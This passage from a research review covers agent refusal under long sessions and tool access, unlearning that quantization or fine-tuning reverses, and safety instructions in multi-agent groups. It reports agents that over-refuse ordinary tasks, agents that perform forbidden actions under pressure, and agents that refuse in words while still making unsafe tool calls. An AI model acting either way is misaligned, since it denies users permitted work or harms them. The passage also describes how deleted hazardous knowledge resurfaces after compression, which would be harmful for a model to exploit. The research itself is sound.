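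Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users can use it. They tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, so developers of larger commercial systems would need to check whether the effect holds for their models.

### Earlier refusals have mixed effects

Refusals earlier in a session can affect later ones too. Sun and colleagues filled the history with up to twenty harmful requests, each followed by a short refusal, then gave the agent either an ordinary task or a harmful one from AgentHarm. The table compares the results with those from a history of twenty ordinary tasks.

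| Model | AgentHarm tasks handled safely at the start | After 20 ordinary tasks | After 20 refusals | Ordinary tasks refused at the start | After 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 78% | 94% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27% | 74% | 92% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 81% | 73% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 63% | 85% | 22% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 74% | 82% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
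| Gemma 4 4B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76% | 88% | 81% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

All seven models refused more ordinary tasks after a history of refusals, though the increase was tiny for Qwen3-30B and Gemma 4 26B. The two Llama models became much stricter with both harmful and ordinary requests. If safe handling is counted as refusal, Llama-3.3-70B's signal detection criterion fell from about 1.6 before the refusals to −0.1 after them, while *d′* rose from about 1.9 to 2.5. Most of the change was therefore a lower threshold for refusing. These values are approximate because the harmful and ordinary tasks came from different tests.

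After the same refusals, Qwen3-30B moved the other way on harmful tasks, handling only 22% of them safely. Gemma 4 4B got worse on both measures, so it became less able to tell harmful tasks from ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that the inserted refusals confused these two models because the wording differed from what they would have written.

The comparison also shows that context length alone does not determine how refusal changes. All seven models became safer on AgentHarm after twenty ordinary tasks, but Grok 4 Fast refused less often on the same benchmark after random padding.

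### Newer models under sustained pressure

Long sessions can also make an agent less safe. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces where a user, or material that the agent reads, pushes the agent towards a forbidden action. The sessions averaged about 15 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the newest models tested, completed a forbidden action in 0% of sessions limited to one turn and 2% of full-length sessions. The older GPT-4o did so in 5% and 22%, respectively.

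These results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues, whose earlier tasks were ordinary and put no pressure on the agent. Some increase in failures is inevitable in longer sessions, because the agent has more chances to fail and one failure makes the whole session count as failed. But the number of turns does not explain everything, since Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 4% of sessions when the simulated user adapted to its replies and in 1% when the user did not.

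Asif and colleagues also measured the opposite error, over-refusal, in matched harmless sessions where the rules permitted the requested action. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 6% of them and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16%. By these figures, both models erred mainly by being too strict, whereas some weaker models often made both errors. The rates cover whole sessions, so they do not show whether the models refused harmless requests more or less often as a session went on.

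### Refusing in words and refusing to act

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often don't refuse them when they have tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same AgentHarm requests in both settings. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and an instruction to use them. Gemma 4 12B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar refusal rates in chat (93.5% and 94.1%), but with tools Gemma's fell to 78.0% and Llama's to 9.6%.

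Much of the drop in refusals appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even when the instructions asked for an ordinary written reply. Llama-3.1-8B refused 39.5% of the requests under those conditions.

Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well using the models' internal activity, which suggests the models had not simply stopped recognising harm. But at the same level of this internal harm signal, a model was less likely to refuse when it had tools. This looks mostly like a higher threshold for refusing, with a smaller loss in how well the signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The study does not establish which stage of training causes the difference. Part of the difference may also come from the scoring, since a language model judged the chat replies while a program checked the tool calls.

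Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. With tools available, five open models made an unsafe call on 10% to 52% of matched versions of those requests. Command R had the lowest rate, partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on 11% of all harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

An agent can refuse a request in writing and still act on it in the same exchange. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found this in all six frontier models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the agent to check that each action was authorised. They counted any call that requested protected data as forbidden, so in some of these cases the agent may have retrieved private records and then declined to reveal them. The written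 refusal would have limited the harm in those cases but not prevented the access.

The wording of the system prompt strongly affected how often models made these calls. The prompts tested included one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Across them, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. A refusal rate measured under one system prompt may therefore not hold under another.

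Counting only tool calls can mislead as well. Nawal and colleagues gave seven small open models a tool that retrieves web pages. About a third of the calls the models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. Mistral-7B's responses were harmful in 67.2% of all cases, although it seemed the most cautious of the seven because it used the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests. It often gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge instead. Inability to use the tool does not explain the models' low use of it for harmful requests, since they called it for 95% to 100% of harmless requests about the same pages.

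### Training refusal for tool use

Training models to refuse harmful requests in plain text can reduce unsafe tool calls. When Nawal and colleagues tried this, unsafe calls became less common in three of the resulting models that still used the tool for harmless requests. Some unsafe calls remained, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once.

Training directly on agent tasks can make a model much too strict. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples, some showing refusals of harmful agent tasks and others showing normal tool use. The model went from handling 60.8% of AgentHarm tasks safely to handling 100% safely. But its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 17.0% on a test of ordinary multi-step tasks, and from 85.6% to 64.8% on API-Bank, because it had largely stopped calling tools despite the training examples of normal tool use.

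## Unlearning: deleted knowledge returns after compression, yet stays unusable when a user supplies it

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in a model. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without the unwanted material, but that costs too much for a large model, so developers edit the already trained model instead.

Ideally, the edited model behaves like the retrained one. In small experiments, researchers can train both and compare them to measure each error. The edited model is too lax if it has more knowledge of the forget set than the retrained model, and too strict if it has less knowledge of the retain set.

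### The objective and its variants

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms,

*L*(θ) = *L*_forget(θ) + α · *L*_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights. The first term penalises the model for still reproducing the forget set, the second penalises it for getting worse on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them.

Gradient ascent uses the simplest forget term. It reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the text in the forget set less probable. The formula has no built-in stopping point, and without a retain term, gradient ascent can ruin the model.

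Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as training proceeds. Let *r* be the logarithm of the ratio of the edited model's probability for a piece of text to the original model's. NPO lowers *r* as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the gradient by 2σ(β*r*), where σ is the logistic function. This factor is 1 at the start, when *r* is 0. With the usual β of 0.1, it falls to 0.24 when *r* reaches −20.

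Other methods train the model to do something instead of recalling the fact. UNDIAL trains it towards altered answers, and JensUn trains it to reply "No idea". RMU disturbs the model's internal activity whenever it processes material from the forget set.

The retain term also has two common forms. One continues ordinary training on the retain set ("retain training" below), and the other keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of the original model ("output matching").

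Developers also protect the rest of the model by making very small edits, which cause problems at low precision. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* notes that three popular benchmarks use learning rates of at most 0.00001, while Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a peak rate of 0.0003.

### Facts that return at four bits

The 21% and 83% figures at the start come from that study, published in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The study tested six unlearning methods on models that had learned either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights to 8 or 4 bits. The table scores the news models' answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answers.

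| Model | Deleted articles, full precision | Deleted articles, 4-bit | Retained articles, full precision | Retained articles, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Retrained without the deleted articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 28.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, output matching | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 46.1 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
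| NPO, output matching | 36.6 | 53.7 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

Compared with the retrained model, both versions of gradient ascent are too strict in full precision and too lax at 4 bits. In full precision, they score slightly lower than the retrained model on the deleted articles and 21 to 32 points lower on the retained ones. At 4 bits, they score about 14 points higher than the retrained model on the deleted articles and roughly the same on the retained ones. NPO with retain training is both too strict and too lax in full precision, but only too lax at 4 bits.

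The results for the novels are less clear. Three of the four methods with a retain term recovered most of the quantized original's ability to continue passages verbatim. But even the original model knew less about the retained material than the retrained model (66.9 compared with 74.5), so the retrained model is a poorer baseline for measuring the strict error.

The study also used a signed measure of privacy leakage. It compares how well an attacker can tell deleted articles from ones the model never saw with how well the same attack works on the retrained model. The original news model scores −99.8 and the retrained one 0. A positive score means that an edit overshot, so the deleted articles look even less familiar to the edited model than to the retrained one. Gradient ascent with retain training scored +87.1 in full precision and −99.1 at 4 bits. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*,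 found the same sign change when they repeated the test, from +109.6 to −79.0. On the novels, every method's score was negative at both precisions.

Rounding to 8 bits had little effect in the original study. Two more elaborate 4-bit techniques, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. Both are designed to preserve the model's behaviour on general text, which does not ensure that an edit concerning a few articles survives.

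How much knowledge seems to return depends on the comparison. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that the unlearned news models kept 13% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 54% at 4 bits. Those figures match the average word-for-word scores of the four methods in the table, divided by the original model's full-precision score. But quantization also harms the original model's memory. Compared with the original at 4 bits, the 4-bit unlearned models kept 92%.

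### Why rounding undoes the edit

A simple quantizer stores each weight *w* as the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ · round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1),

where *N* is the number of bits and max|*w*| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.10 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the edit vanishes. At 8 bits the step is one sixteenth as large, or 0.00625. The old value then rounds to 0.31875 and the new one to 0.3375, so the edit survives.

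An edit smaller than the quantization step can survive rounding. Moving a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, for example, crosses the boundary at 0.35, so the stored value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, quantization erases about four in five edits of 0.02 and makes the rest five times as large.

Mishra and Mehreen measured how many weight edits survive rounding by comparing the original news model with one unlearned by gradient ascent and retain training. Unlearning had left 83% of the weights unchanged, and the average change was only 0.00003. After rounding to 4 bits with a separate step size for each weight matrix, 99.94% of the weights were the same in both models.

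At 8 bits the two models still shared 99.00% of their weights, yet models unlearned by this method regain almost no deleted knowledge at that precision. The edit must survive in the remaining 1%, so a high overlap alone does not show that a model has recovered its knowledge. The 4-bit overlap would probably be lower in real deployments, because common quantizers divide each matrix into smaller groups of weights and give each group its own, usually finer, quantization step.

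Wang and colleagues offer a second explanation, which concerns how fragile the forgetting is. They treat quantization as a small push Δ*W* on the weights. For a loss with slope *g* and curvature *H* at the unlearned model, the push changes the loss by approximately

*g*ᵀΔ*W* + ½ Δ*W*ᵀ*H*Δ*W*.

If the unlearned model sits in a sharp minimum, or narrow valley, even a small change to its weights raises the loss noticeably. Wang and colleagues plotted the losses around one unlearned news model and found a narrow valley for forgetting and a much flatter one for retained knowledge. That would explain why rounding the weights damages the forgetting more than the model's other abilities. The plot covers only two random directions among billions, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

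Khan and Sohel (2026) explain in *DurableUn* why small edits should lead to such fragile forgetting. If unlearning raises the loss on the forget set by *M* while moving the weights by at most ρ, the slope of the loss must be at least *M*/ρ somewhere along the way. Achieving a lot of forgetting with a small change in the weights therefore requires a steep loss surface.

They then conclude that quantization must restore a large amount of knowledge, which does not follow. A steep slope means that a shift in the wrong direction would restore a lot, but a shift the other way would deepen the forgetting, and the direction depends on the rounding errors.

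### Different compressors, different directions

Khan and Sohel found errors in both directions in their own tests. They made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model unlearn facts about invented authors from TOFU, a widely used benchmark. To do this, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. In most of their experiments, they simulated quantization by rounding. After unlearning with gradient ascent, simulated 4-bit quantization raised accuracy on the deleted facts from 0.028 to 0.262 and hardly changed accuracy on the retained facts.

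They also merged the adapters into the model and compressed the result with real software. One format was NF4, a popular 4-bit format whose sixteen levels are closer together near zero, where most weights are. The table shows accuracy on the deleted facts.

| Method | 16-bit | 8-bit | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.014 |
| GradDiff (gradient ascent with retain training) | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
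| SalUn (edits only the most relevant weights) | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DurableUn (their own method) | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

For gradient ascent and GradDiff, 8-bit storage restored some knowledge, while NF4, a 4-bit format, removed more. An operator who knew only that 4-bit rounding reverses unlearning would have expected NF4 to be riskier.

These changes are small, however. Merging the adapter raised gradient ascent's accuracy from 0.028 to 0.070, and 8-bit storage then added about as much. Khan and Sohel do not report the compressed models' accuracy on retained facts, so the lower NF4 scores could reflect general damage as well as deeper forgetting.

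Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu found the opposite with NF4 in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026). They used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a similar Llama model, and NF4 raised the model's accuracy on that material after every gradient-based method. The paper gives the rise as 6 to 7 percentage points in one place and no more than 5 in another. They edited the model's own weights rather than an adapter, and calculated that typical edits were 47 to 828 times smaller than NF4's narrowest step. An adapter may produce a different pattern of edits, which could explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

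The effect of compression also depends on the deleted material. When Khan and Sohel used facts about ten famous historical figures, simulated 4-bit rounding lowered the gradient-ascent model's accuracy on the deleted facts from 0.110 to 0.030.

Khan and Sohel conclude from simulated 8-bit results that 8-bit storage is harmless, but those results are suspect. Accuracy on the deleted facts was 0.000 for every method, including three that had failed to remove the facts and left accuracies of 0.58 to 0.64 before rounding. Mild rounding should not erase that much knowledge, so the simulation probably broke the models or the scoring. Accuracy on retained facts would help distinguish the two, but they don't report it for this setting. In their tests with real 8-bit software, no model scored zero.

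### The price of forgetting that survives

One remedy is to make bigger edits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes SURE, which raises the learning rate to between 5 and 20 times the usual 0.00001 and limits the damage by editing only the parts of the model most involved in producing the deleted text. Wang and colleagues instead simulate rounding during unlearning for the small share of weights where forgetting is most fragile. They also edit only layers that affect the forget set much more than the retain set. The table compares the two remedies on the news articles at 4 bits. Each cell gives the score on deleted articles, followed by the score on retained ones.

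| Remedy | Gradient ascent, output matching | NPO, retain training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9 / 45.8 | 51.4 / 48.2 |
| SURE | 34.6 / 32.5 | 35.9 / 32.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | 33.0 / 38.9 | 34.3 / 37.2 |

The retrained model scores 36.0 and 46.5 at 4 bits. Both remedies therefore bring knowledge of the deleted articles down to about the right level, but they also remove knowledge the model should have kept. Wang and colleagues' method lowers scores on retained articles by 8 to 9 points, and SURE lowers them by 14.

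A retain set can also miss some of the damage from unlearning. On the novels, SURE with gradient ascent and retain training raised the model's score on retained material from 44.2 to 49.3 in full precision. But its score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a test of truthfulness and from 6.7 to 0.0 on general trivia.

Khan and Sohel's own remedy, DurableUn, adds a second forget term, calculated on a rounded copy of the weights. Accuracy on the deleted facts stayed near 0.04 at every precision, and Khan and Sohel award the model a "durability certificate". But accuracy on the retained facts was 0.045, compared with 0.521 for ordinary gradient ascent, so the model had lost both groups of facts almost equally. With a weaker second term, it kept more of the retained facts (0.317) but also more of the deleted ones (0.275).

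They argue that this trade-off is unavoidable and say that no setting they tried met all three of their goals: scores of at most 0.05 on deleted facts in full precision, at most 0.05 on deleted facts at a simulated 4 bits, and at least 0.50 on retained facts. But their detailed results show that SalUn, with its original settings, met all three in one of three runs, scoring 0.013, 0.044 and 0.564. The other two runs missed only the 4-bit goal, with 0.055 and 0.056. The trade-off is real for the methods they tested, but their results do not show that it is unavoidable.

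Sadhu and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by editing fewer weights by larger amounts. Their method, MANSU, traces which parts of the model produce the answers to be deleted and trains only about 3% of the weights. It then enlarges any edit to those weights that is smaller than NF4's narrowest step. In their main test, compression to NF4 lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points. General knowledge scores stayed within 3 points of the original model's, although the stated goal was 2.

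Their claim that this enlargement guarantees every edit survives holds only where NF4's steps are narrowest. Larger weights fall where the steps are wider, and an edit as wide as the narrowest step can vanish there. Their software also uses an approximate step size.

Mishra and Mehreen's remedy did not work, though they report that it did. QUAIL penalises the unlearned model if its raw output scores on the forget set stay too close to the original's. At 4 bits, the plain method scored 49.5 on deleted articles. The ten versions with the penalty scored between 47.4 and 53.1, close to the original model's 54.4 at 4 bits. The penalty acts on outputs, which can change a lot through many weight changes that are each too small to survive rounding.

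JensUn (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025, *Unlearning That Lasts*) has the best reported balance. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Early in training, when "No idea" is a very unlikely answer, this measure produces only small updates, so the model does not move abruptly away from its original state.

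JensUn reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 76% to 0% on 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events. Its accuracy on new questions about related events fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. Singh and colleagues report that quantizing the model to 8 or 4 bits did not bring the deleted facts back. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as in studies where quantization reversed the unlearning, so unlearning with a small learning rate can survive quantization.

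A method that teaches a fixed refusal could make a model refuse too often. Singh and colleagues found a refusal or a garbled answer in 4.2% of 4,000 replies to related questions. The training set also had 4,000 retain questions, so these may have been the same questions, and the rate could be higher on ones the model has not seen.

Fine-tuning a model after unlearning can also bring deleted knowledge back. Singh and colleagues trained their unlearned models on 200 unrelated questions about subjects such as geography and biology. Accuracy on the deleted facts rose from 2% to 51% for the model unlearned with GradDiff, and from 0% to 3% for the one unlearned with JensUn. GradDiff had evidently hidden most of the facts without removing them.

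### Facts the model cannot use when a user supplies them

A company might delete a customer's records from a model, and the customer might later paste them into a prompt. The model should no longer recall the records unaided, but it should still be able to use them from the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar et al., 2026) tested whether unlearned models can do this.

They used TOFU's invented authors and two models, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-8B. After unlearning 5% of the authors, they asked each question twice. The direct version contained only the question. The contextual version also contained the correct answer, with an instruction to answer from that text. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 1.

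All six unlearning methods tested made Gemma worse at using an answer supplied in the context, by between 15.5% and 100%. When the context said that the author Hina Ameen grew up in Karachi, a model unlearned with NPO answered that she grew up in Tokyo. RMU produced strings of meaningless syllables.

| Model and method | Direct | Contextual | Direct, with repair | Contextual, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
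| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

A perfect model would score near 0 on the direct questions and 1 on the contextual ones, so the first two columns measure both errors in the same model. RMU errs almost entirely by being too strict and UNDIAL mainly by being too lax, while NPO makes the two errors about equally. The direct scores overstate leakage somewhat, because TOFU includes yes-or-no questions that a model can guess.

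RMU would rank first on conventional tests because it removes the facts completely and leaves the model's other knowledge largely intact (0.60 on a combined measure for Gemma, compared with 0.57 for NPO). Its failure appears only when the prompt contains the deleted material.

Peng and colleagues think the forget term causes the problem because it penalises the words of the answer wherever they come from, so the model avoids them even when it should copy them from the prompt. UNDIAL, which trains towards a new answer rather than only penalising the old one, did less harm.

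Their repair adds a third term to the objective. It gives the model each deleted fact as context and penalises it for answering differently from the original model:

*L*_context = average of KL(*p*_new(· | question, context) ‖ *p*_original(· | question, context)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first distribution is from the second. With this term, contextual scores rose to at least 0.95 for all three methods in both models. NPO's direct score also rose by 0.06 in both models, which means they revealed slightly more of the deleted knowledge.

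The supplied context was usually the reference answer itself, which made the task easy. Contextual scores fell when Peng and colleagues placed the fact in longer text or added conflicting statements, though the repaired models still did much better than the unrepaired ones. The researchers did not test multi-turn conversations or documents retrieved from a large collection.

### When the forgotten knowledge is dangerous

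For private or copyrighted material, it is an error for the model to fail to use text supplied in the prompt, because the user already has that text and the failure protects nobody. Peng and colleagues limit their argument to such "benign but protected" content.

The case is harder for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers remove it to limit what users can do with the model's help, and a user who pastes in part of a method from a scientific paper may want help with the missing parts. Researchers have also shown that a model can work out the rest of a forgotten concept from descriptions in the prompt. From this point of view, a model that cannot use the supplied text is working as the developer intended.

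But a user gains little when the model repeats a sentence they just typed, and some people have good reasons to work with hazardous text. A safety officer may need a summary of a laboratory's protocol, and a moderator may need to know whether a post contains real instructions. Unlearning does not distinguish these users from an attacker. RMU's meaningless output is also worse than a refusal, because the user cannot tell whether the system has declined or broken down.

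Whether the model repeats supplied information or extends it therefore matters. Preventing it from repeating the information is too strict in nearly every case, but preventing it from extending the information may be the purpose of the unlearning. Peng and colleagues mostly measured repetition. Their repair could restore both abilities, because it pulls the whole response back towards the original model's. In one example, the repaired model pieced together an author's full name from separate clues, which is harmless for a name but might not be for a synthesis route. Developers who use the repair on hazardous material would need to test whether the model can extend what users supply, and might have to rely on refusal training or a filter to block requests that remain dangerous.

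### Benchmarks that missed both errors

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had already warned that unlearning tests were too easy to pass. They found that 82% of 72 papers from 2024 relied on one list of questions about the forget set and another about the retain set. Nearly half of the papers used one of five benchmarks.

They then made small changes to popular benchmarks without trying to trick the models, keeping every question in ordinary English and on the benchmark's topic. Some changes drew out facts a model had supposedly forgotten, and others made it fail on material it should have kept. Singh and colleagues report that rewording a question or altering one multiple-choice option was enough to recover correct answers.

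Models were especially prone to fail when a question involved both deleted and retained material. Most benchmarks keep the two apart, so they do not test the mixed questions where over-forgetting is most likely. Thaker and colleagues also point out that the right score is sometimes unclear. If a question meant to test retained knowledge depends partly on the deleted material, successful unlearning should make the model worse at answering it.

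Testing for leaks has improved since then. Singh and colleagues write 15 paraphrases of each question and ask each paraphrase both alone and after three unrelated questions with answers. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every time. After unlearning, measured accuracy on deleted facts was up to 43 percentage points higher with this test than when they asked each question once. They also grade answers with a language model instead of by word overlap, because a wrong answer can share many words with the correct one. The model's grades agreed closely with those of six people on 360 answers.

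Tests for over-forgetting have improved less. Singh and colleagues ask about neighbouring events that the model did not see in training, such as other space missions after it has unlearned the Challenger disaster. They average these results over paraphrases, but count a single correct answer about the unlearned event as a leak. Counting leaks this way suits a legal duty to delete data, but it makes leakage look larger than over-forgetting, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

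Testing compressed models is also becoming more common, and a developer who plans to release a 4-bit model needs results for that version. But there appear to be no tests of whether a compressed model can use the deleted fact when the prompt supplies it. If rounding returns the weights almost to their original values, as it seems to in the news models, the compressed model should be able to use the fact again as well as recall it. The same model would then be too strict in full precision and too lax at 4 bits. If a method's edits survive rounding, the compressed model would probably still have trouble using supplied facts, unless the method included a repair like that of Peng and colleagues.

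## Safety instructions in groups of agents: a reported benefit in English and harm in Japanese

Unlike unlearning, which changes a model's weights, a safety instruction changes only the prompt, so an operator can add one to any model. In products where several agents share work and read one another's messages, the operator can instruct some or all of them. Fukui reports that such an instruction made groups of agents behave better in English and worse in Japanese. If so, an operator would do better to leave it out when the agents work in Japanese.

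Fukui is a psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, some of whom learn to express remorse in treatment without changing their behaviour. Fukui looked for a similar gap between words and behaviour in AI agents, using 1,584 simulated group conversations across four studies. The abstract describes all four as preregistered, but Study 1, which produced the main result, was exploratory. Fukui did not expect the reversal between English and Japanese, and the results supported none of the four hypotheses from the pilot.

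### Ten characters under pressure

In each run, ten copies of a language model play fixed characters, such as a nurse and a security guard, who spend a week in a residential facility under an authority figure. The demands on them escalate over 15 turns. On turn 4 they must describe their sexual desires, on turn 5 they must have sexual contact, and on turn 12 they must expel someone into freezing weather. Studies 1 to 3 used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

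The safety instruction, about 200 tokens long, contains six principles, including a ban on taking part in coercion, and requires the agent to "internally verify" every response against them. It was in English even when the agents spoke another language, which Fukui considers typical of real products.

### What the index counts

A program searches each conversation for three things:

- private monologue, meaning text in brackets or asterisks that marks a character's thoughts
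- sexual content, based on a list of 32 to 40 words per language
- protective speech, based on a list of 31 to 43 words per language.

It standardises each measure by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a *z*-score. The Collective Pathology Index is then

index = *z*(monologue) + *z*(sexual content) − *z*(protective speech).

No person or model judges whether the group harmed anyone. Fukui checked the keyword counts against manual labels for 200 utterances and found close agreement (a Cohen's kappa above 0.85). This supports the accuracy of the counts, but it doesn't show that a higher index means more harm.

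An agent that names a sexual act to refuse it may add to the sexual content. The monologue measure is even more doubtful. An agent told to verify its responses internally may write down more private thoughts, so following the instruction could itself raise the index.

Word lists can also work differently in different languages. For a related measure, the program counted the Japanese word *minasan* ("everyone") as a reference to an individual because it ends in the honorific *-san*. Correcting this error raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio of group words to individual words from 1.4:1 to 1,555:1.

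The standardisation in Study 1 also cannot have been done as Fukui describes, within each combination of language and share of instructed agents. That would give every combination an average of exactly zero, and the published averages are not zero.

### Opposite trends in two languages

Study 1 had 15 runs for each combination. The table shows the average index.

| Agents with the instruction | English | Japanese |
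|---|---|---|
| None | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 2 of 10 | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 5 of 10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 8 of 10 | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| All 10 | −1.22 | +1.00 |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples. The difference between groups with no instructed agents and groups with ten was *g* = −1.844 in English (*p* < .001) and *g* = +0.771 in Japanese (*p* = .038). The confidence interval for Japanese runs from 0.06 to 1.92, so the harm could range from negligible to very large. A formal test of whether the effects are opposite would depend on the Japanese result, which is the weaker of the two.

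However, when all ten agents had the instruction, they refused the forced intimacy on turn 5 more often in Japanese (74% of cases) than in English (37%). On turns 12 and 13, when the group had to expel someone, the refusal rates were 57% and 48% in Japanese and 11% and 2% in English. Fukui gives the Japanese refusals less weight because they appealed to the group ("let us all protect each other") and did not confront a particular person or act. Even so, it is hard to see the Japanese groups as more harmful when they refused the expulsion far more often.

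These figures compare the two languages, so they do not isolate the effect of the instruction. For turn 14, Fukui does report Japanese refusals both without the instruction (52%) and with it (74%), which suggests that the instruction helped. But the study also reports 38% and 27% for fully instructed Japanese groups on that turn, so this evidence is weak too.

Fukui also concludes that the instructed agents were the source of the harm in Japanese. In Japanese groups where half the agents had the instruction, those agents scored +0.28 and the others −0.71. The instructed agents also scored higher in the equivalent English groups, at +0.90 compared with +0.13, although the English pattern is supposed to be the reverse.

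### Sixteen languages

Study 2 repeated the experiment in sixteen languages, with 1,174 runs. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the index was higher or lower with ten instructed agents than with none, which gave two groups of eight. The printed changes do not match the averages beside them, so the table shows both the printed change and the one calculated from the averages.

| Language | Change calculated from the averages | Printed change |
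|---|---|---|
| French | +0.44 | +1.23 |
| Chinese | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| Japanese | +0.21 | +0.77 |
| Dutch | +0.19 | +1.87 |
| Korean | +0.17 | +0.15 |
| Arabic | +0.12 | +0.69 |
| Thai | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Italian | +0.01 | +1.52 |
| Swedish | −0.13 | −0.72 |
| Portuguese | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Turkish | −0.27 | −1.64 |
| German | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| Polish | −0.51 | −0.47 |
| Russian | −0.69 | −1.83 |
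| English | −1.03 | −2.49 |
| Spanish | −1.04 | −0.39 |

The calculated changes are probably correct, since they agree with the group averages in another of Fukui's tables (+0.19 and −0.53). Two of the printed figures seem to come from Study 1, where +0.77 is the Hedges' *g* for Japanese and −2.49 is the raw difference for English. The signs are the same in both columns, but most of the apparent harm is much smaller in the calculated column.

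Fukui reports that the two groups of languages do not overlap (*p* < .001), but the languages were sorted by whether the index rose or fell, so the groups could not overlap. A preregistered test gives better evidence that the instruction's effect differs between the groups (*p* = .0003). The index fell reliably in the group of eight languages where the instruction helped, while the rise in the other eight was too small to distinguish from zero.

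Almost all of the difference comes from private monologue, as the average changes in each component show.

| Component | Languages where the index rose | Languages where the index fell |
|---|---|---|
| Private monologue | +0.50 | −0.06 |
| Sexual content | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| Protective speech | +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Index | +0.19 | −0.53 |

Without the monologue component, the index would fall in both groups, by about 0.3 and 0.5. Fukui tried 27 ways of weighting the components and found a significant difference between the groups every time, but none of the weightings excluded monologue. These results are averages over eight languages, so they do not rule out a real increase in harm in Japanese.

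A second measure, the Dissociation Index, adds monologue and protective speech and subtracts sexual content. It rose with the instruction in 15 of the 16 languages, which Fukui interprets as a growing gap between what agents say and what they do. But the index would also rise if the instruction worked as intended, increasing protective speech and reducing sexual content.

Fukui also looked for a cultural explanation, using the Power Distance Index, a national scale of how far people accept unequal power. The index correlated with the rise in dissociation (*r* = 0.474, *p* = .064), though the abstract wrongly describes this as a correlation with the split between the two groups of languages. Fukui counts the result as support because *r* exceeded a preregistered threshold of 0.3. But the first batch of runs had already shown a correlation with the index, and with only 16 languages, two unrelated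 measures would pass that threshold about one time in eight.

### A remedy that raised the index

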